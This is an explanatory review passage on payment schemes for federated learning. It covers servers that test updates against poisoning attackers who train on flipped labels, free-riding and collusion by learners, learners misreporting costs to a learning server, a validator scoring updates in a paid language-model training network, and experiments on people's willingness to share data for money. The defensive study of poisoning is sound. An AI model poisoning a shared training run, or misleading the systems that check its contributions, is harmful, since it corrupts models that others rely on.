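The server can instead test each update and pay only for those that pass. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) uses such a test against poisoning, in which malicious learners send updates that make the model worse. The server knows what share of learners is malicious, but not which ones. It measures the error of every returned model on 200 correctly labelled examples that it keeps private. If the error is below 2.5, it pays the learner 10 and includes the model in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model.

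Taking part costs each learner 2, so an honest learner profits if it passes more than one time in five, and an attacker loses money if it passes less often.

Commey and colleagues simulated 100 learners with unevenly spread data over 40 rounds. The attackers trained on wrong labels, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 4 became a 5. These are the accuracies when half of the learners were attackers:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
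|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43.5% | 35.4% |
| Krum: use only the update most similar to others | 81.6% | 0.3% |
| Test before paying | 96.7% | 80.7% |

The gain over plain averaging on MNIST is 51.7 percentage points in the abstract but 53.2 in the table. Commey and colleagues also describe Krum's 0.3% accuracy as close to random. Guessing among ten categories would give 10%, so the model had probably learned the attackers' labels.

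The high accuracy comes from discarding bad updates, and would be the same if the server paid nobody. The simulated attackers kept attacking for all 40 rounds even though they lost 2 each round. The proof that poisoning is unprofitable applies to attackers who only want money, but a competitor who wants to ruin the model might accept that loss.

Free-riders would also pass the test and be paid. With the usual error measure for ten categories, a model that assigns them equal probability has an error of 2.30, which is low enough to pass. A learner that returned the server's own model would pass too and earn 10 without the cost of training, while honest learners keep 8 after that cost. Commey and colleagues' game leaves out this option because learners can only send an honest or a poisoned update, and both cost the same.

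A stricter server could require each update to improve on the current model. This would catch plain free-riding, but it could exclude learners with unusual data. Suppose the server's test photos have the same mix as the four phones' photos, so that the best weight is 0.4. If the model starts at 0, a city phone's update of 0.2 brings it closer to 0.4 and passes. The village phone's 1.0 is further from 0.4 than 0 is, so the server rejects it, even though the model can't get past 0.2 without it.

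The test needs only modest computation. The server runs 200 images through each of 100 models per round, or 20,000 in total, while the learners go through their images three times, which makes 180,000 if together they hold the full MNIST training set. The test's other requirements are harder to meet. The server needs a clean set of examples, which it may not have if it depends on learners' private data, and it needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

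*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a live system that anyone could join, which paid participants in cryptocurrency tokens to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. A computer called a validator scored participants by how much each update lowered the model's error. It could test only five participants per round, and the raw scores varied so much from round to round that it used them only to rank those five.

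Participants could see one another's updates and might have copied them. To detect copying, the validator assigned each participant its own data and checked whether the participant's update reduced the error more on that data than on other data. The validator can't run this check when the data is private, because it has to know what each learner is supposed to train on. Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge that a single harmful update can get through before the validator lowers its sender's score.

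In *CoSIFL*, a Stackelberg game by Xie, Zhang and Yin (2025), each learner tests the shared model on its own private data and raises an alarm if it suspects an attack. The server pays for data and for reliable alarms. Reliability is hard to reward because, if attacks occur in one round out of twenty, a learner that tests nothing and never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time. Xie and colleagues also point out that the noise learners add for privacy blurs the signals that determine their pay.

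### Fines and reported costs

Learners who want the finished model have a reason to free-ride even without pay. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula under which a learner that would use ten examples if it trained alone has no reason to use any once the others supply ten. The paper's mechanism, FACT, fines learners who use a different amount of data than they would alone. That amount depends on a learner's costs, so learners could claim high costs to reduce their fines.

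To encourage honest reports, the server puts learners into random groups of three and rewards the one whose reported cost is in the middle. If a learner thinks its cost is as likely to be above as below anyone else's, an honest report gives it the best chance of winning. But a learner with a new phone may know its costs are low. If only 10% of learners have lower costs, an honest report wins 18% of the time, while a report of the typical cost wins 50%. Such a learner would gain by overstating its costs at least a little.

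Bornstein and colleagues trained real image classifiers with 16 learners and found that learners did best when they reported their costs honestly. However, they drew each learner's competitors' costs from a distribution centred on that learner's own true cost, so the honest report was in the middle by construction. Their mechanism, FACT, also assumes that learners don't collude and that the server can observe how much data they really use, so it protects against lies about costs but not about the amount of data used.

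### Playing more than once

Learners who expect several rounds may hold back in the early ones to hide their costs, as they could to hide their ties. Suppose a server spends a budget of 25 per round on one learner from Sarikaya and Ercetin's game, with κc = 0.5. If the server knows κc, it offers a price of 5, and the learner supplies five units and keeps 12.5 after its costs.

If the server has to learn the cost from the learner's behaviour, the learner can act as if κc were 2. At a price of 5, it then supplies only 1.25 units and keeps 5.5, 7 less than with honest behaviour. The server overestimates the learner's cost and raises the price to 10. From then on, the learner supplies 2.5 units per round and keeps 21.9, 9.4 more than with honest behaviour. One round at the higher price more than recovers the initial loss, and the server gets half the work for the same money.

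Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, show that a follower can always compute the best, or nearly the best, false payoffs to imitate. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, offer a defence for several kinds of game, including pricing with unknown demand. Their algorithms assume that each response is only approximately the best one, so they can tolerate moderate deception. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most games, though a particular pricing game may be an exception. A simpler remedy is to use each learner's responses only to set other learners' prices, so that nobody can raise their own price by holding back.

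Repetition can also make learners more cooperative. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, study organizations that repeatedly train a model together. In a single round, those that value accuracy least relative to their costs contribute nothing. Over many rounds, some of them may contribute to avoid punishment. Suppose an organization saves 2 by shirking once but loses 1 in every later round because the others stop cooperating. If it values each round at δ times the one before, it keeps cooperating if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, so δ must be at least two thirds.

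In simulations, the agreement reduced the number of free-riders by up to 99.3% and increased the data used by up to 82.3%. Zhang and colleagues assume that information is complete and that the server can verify contributions. The threat is also more credible among hospitals that train every week than among millions of phone owners who never learn who else took part.

The same kind of threat can also sustain collusion against the server. In the fixed-pool example, four learners share 100 and keep 6.25 each after costs. If they all agreed to contribute next to nothing, each would keep almost 25. One of them could break the agreement by contributing slightly more and take nearly the whole pool, but would then keep only 6.25 in every later round. The agreement holds if δ is at least 0.8. Requiring a minimum total contribution would limit the harm to the server. A fixed price per unit gives learners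 less reason to collude, because each learner's pay doesn't depend on how much the others contribute.

All these calculations involve only one server. A rival would force it to pay learners more. In the contract example, where each unit is worth 4, the best per-unit price was 2. A second server with the same needs could attract all the learners by offering 2.1, and the two would outbid each other until the price was close to 4 and neither made much profit.

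### Who gets paid in practice

To train its keyboard's language models on people's phones, Google keeps the burden on users low instead of paying them. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) calls this low burden a key requirement, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) presents twenty language models trained this way.

In these systems, phone owners hardly make the decision that the pricing games describe. Phones train the model automatically while charging, and Google's server sets how long they wait before reporting again. Paying per round could persuade owners to charge their phones more often or leave a setting switched on, but owners couldn't choose their participation level as finely as the formulas assume.

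Bittensor, the network used by Lidin and colleagues, does pay for training, though its participants run powerful graphics processors instead of phones. During the first half of the run, the model's error fell faster than that of a centrally trained comparison model with the standard amount of data per participant, but by the end the two models were about equally good. Lidin and colleagues take the faster early drop as a sign that participants processed extra data or tuned their settings to earn more. That is plausible, but they had no second group with a different payment rule.

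People on the same network have also responded to payment in unwanted ways. An earlier scheme there gave the whole reward to whoever had the best model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that this encouraged participants to hoard their models, so the new system pays in proportion to work. Lidin and colleagues chose a rule between the two, with pay proportional to the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score. If an account that scores 2 above the lowest earns 4, splitting the same machines between two accounts that each score 1 above it earns only 2 in total.

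Friends may take part without payment. *FedFlex* (2025), a live test of film recommendations for Netflix users, recruited family, friends and acquaintances of the researchers and offered them nothing. Thirteen people took part at least once over two weeks, and ten completed the study. This is too few to estimate how strong a social tie has to be for someone to join unpaid. The participants were also doing the researchers a favour, which is different from joining because their friends had joined.

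### What people do when offered money

The best evidence on prices comes from an experiment outside federated learning. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024) asked 6,325 people to share several years of their Amazon purchases. Everyone received $1.50 for the survey, whether or not they shared. Some could also earn a randomly assigned bonus of 5, 20 or 50 cents for sharing, and half saw all of their data before deciding.

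Without a bonus or a look at the data, 76.5% shared. A bonus of 50 cents raised this to 83.0%, while 5 cents made no significant difference. The larger bonus was an expensive way to get more data because it also went to people who would have shared anyway. Of every 100 people offered 50 cents, 83 received it, for a total of $41.50, but only 6.5 of them were additional, so each additional person cost about $6.40.

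Showing people their data increased sharing about as much as raising the bonus from 20 to 50 cents. With a preview, 83.4% shared their data for 20 cents, while 83.0% did so for 50 cents without one. Adding a preview to the 50-cent bonus raised the share to 88.8%. A payoff formula that contains only a price and a cost has no term for this effect. A server that estimated learners' costs from their responses would therefore estimate a lower cost, although the only change was that learners had seen their data.

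People's answers about hypothetical payments are a poor guide to how they respond to real ones. Berke and colleagues asked people who had refused a real offer whether they would share their data for a higher bonus. The proportion who agreed rose by 24 percentage points per dollar in the real offers, but by only 4 in the hypothetical ones. Part of this gap may be because people who had just refused wanted to be consistent. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about studies such as *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), in which 833 people chose between imaginary offers. That study's designers also considered that a higher payment might make sharing seem riskier, whereas in the pricing games a higher payment never attracts fewer learners.

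The Amazon study doesn't provide a price for federated learning. Its participants already did online surveys for money, had downloaded their purchase history before the offer, and handed over a file once. A learner in federated learning keeps its raw data but repeatedly lets its phone be used for training. It is even less clear how much people would charge to accept a little less privacy noise. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) noted that researchers had done very little work on people's preferences for this kind of protection. The games that let learners choose a privacy budget assume a cost for it.

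### Simulated owners on real hardware

Most of the evidence for the pricing games comes from simulated payoffs. Sarikaya and Ercetin, Pandey and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues all used simulated learners that follow a payoff formula. *Trading Data For Learning* also relies on numerical simulations. These studies can reveal mistakes in a derivation and show that one payment rule does better than another if the formula is right, but they don't test whether real learners behave as the formula assumes.

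Training on real devices fills some of the gaps. *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026) lists what simulations usually simplify, including unstable connections, moving devices and varying power supplies, and warns that simulations may overestimate performance. A hardware test can measure how long a round takes, how much energy it uses and how many devices drop out. But it can't measure human choices, because test devices such as Luo and colleagues' Raspberry Pis have no owners who might want to use them for something else, doubt the privacy promise or try to get paid without contributing.

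To measure those reactions, researchers would have to offer randomly chosen prices to real phone owners and see who stays. Health researchers already run similar trials. In *Impact of Ecological Momentary Assessment Participation on Short-Term Smoking Cessation*, one group of app users earned money for answering at least half of the app's questions, and more for answering more, while the other group earned money only for separate surveys. *Examining the effectiveness of financial vs. social incentives to participate* (Ridwan, Carter and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan to compare the two kinds of incentives in a smartphone study of well-being. Answering questions takes more attention than leaving a phone to train overnight, so even good results from such trials would give only a rough idea of the right price for federated learning.
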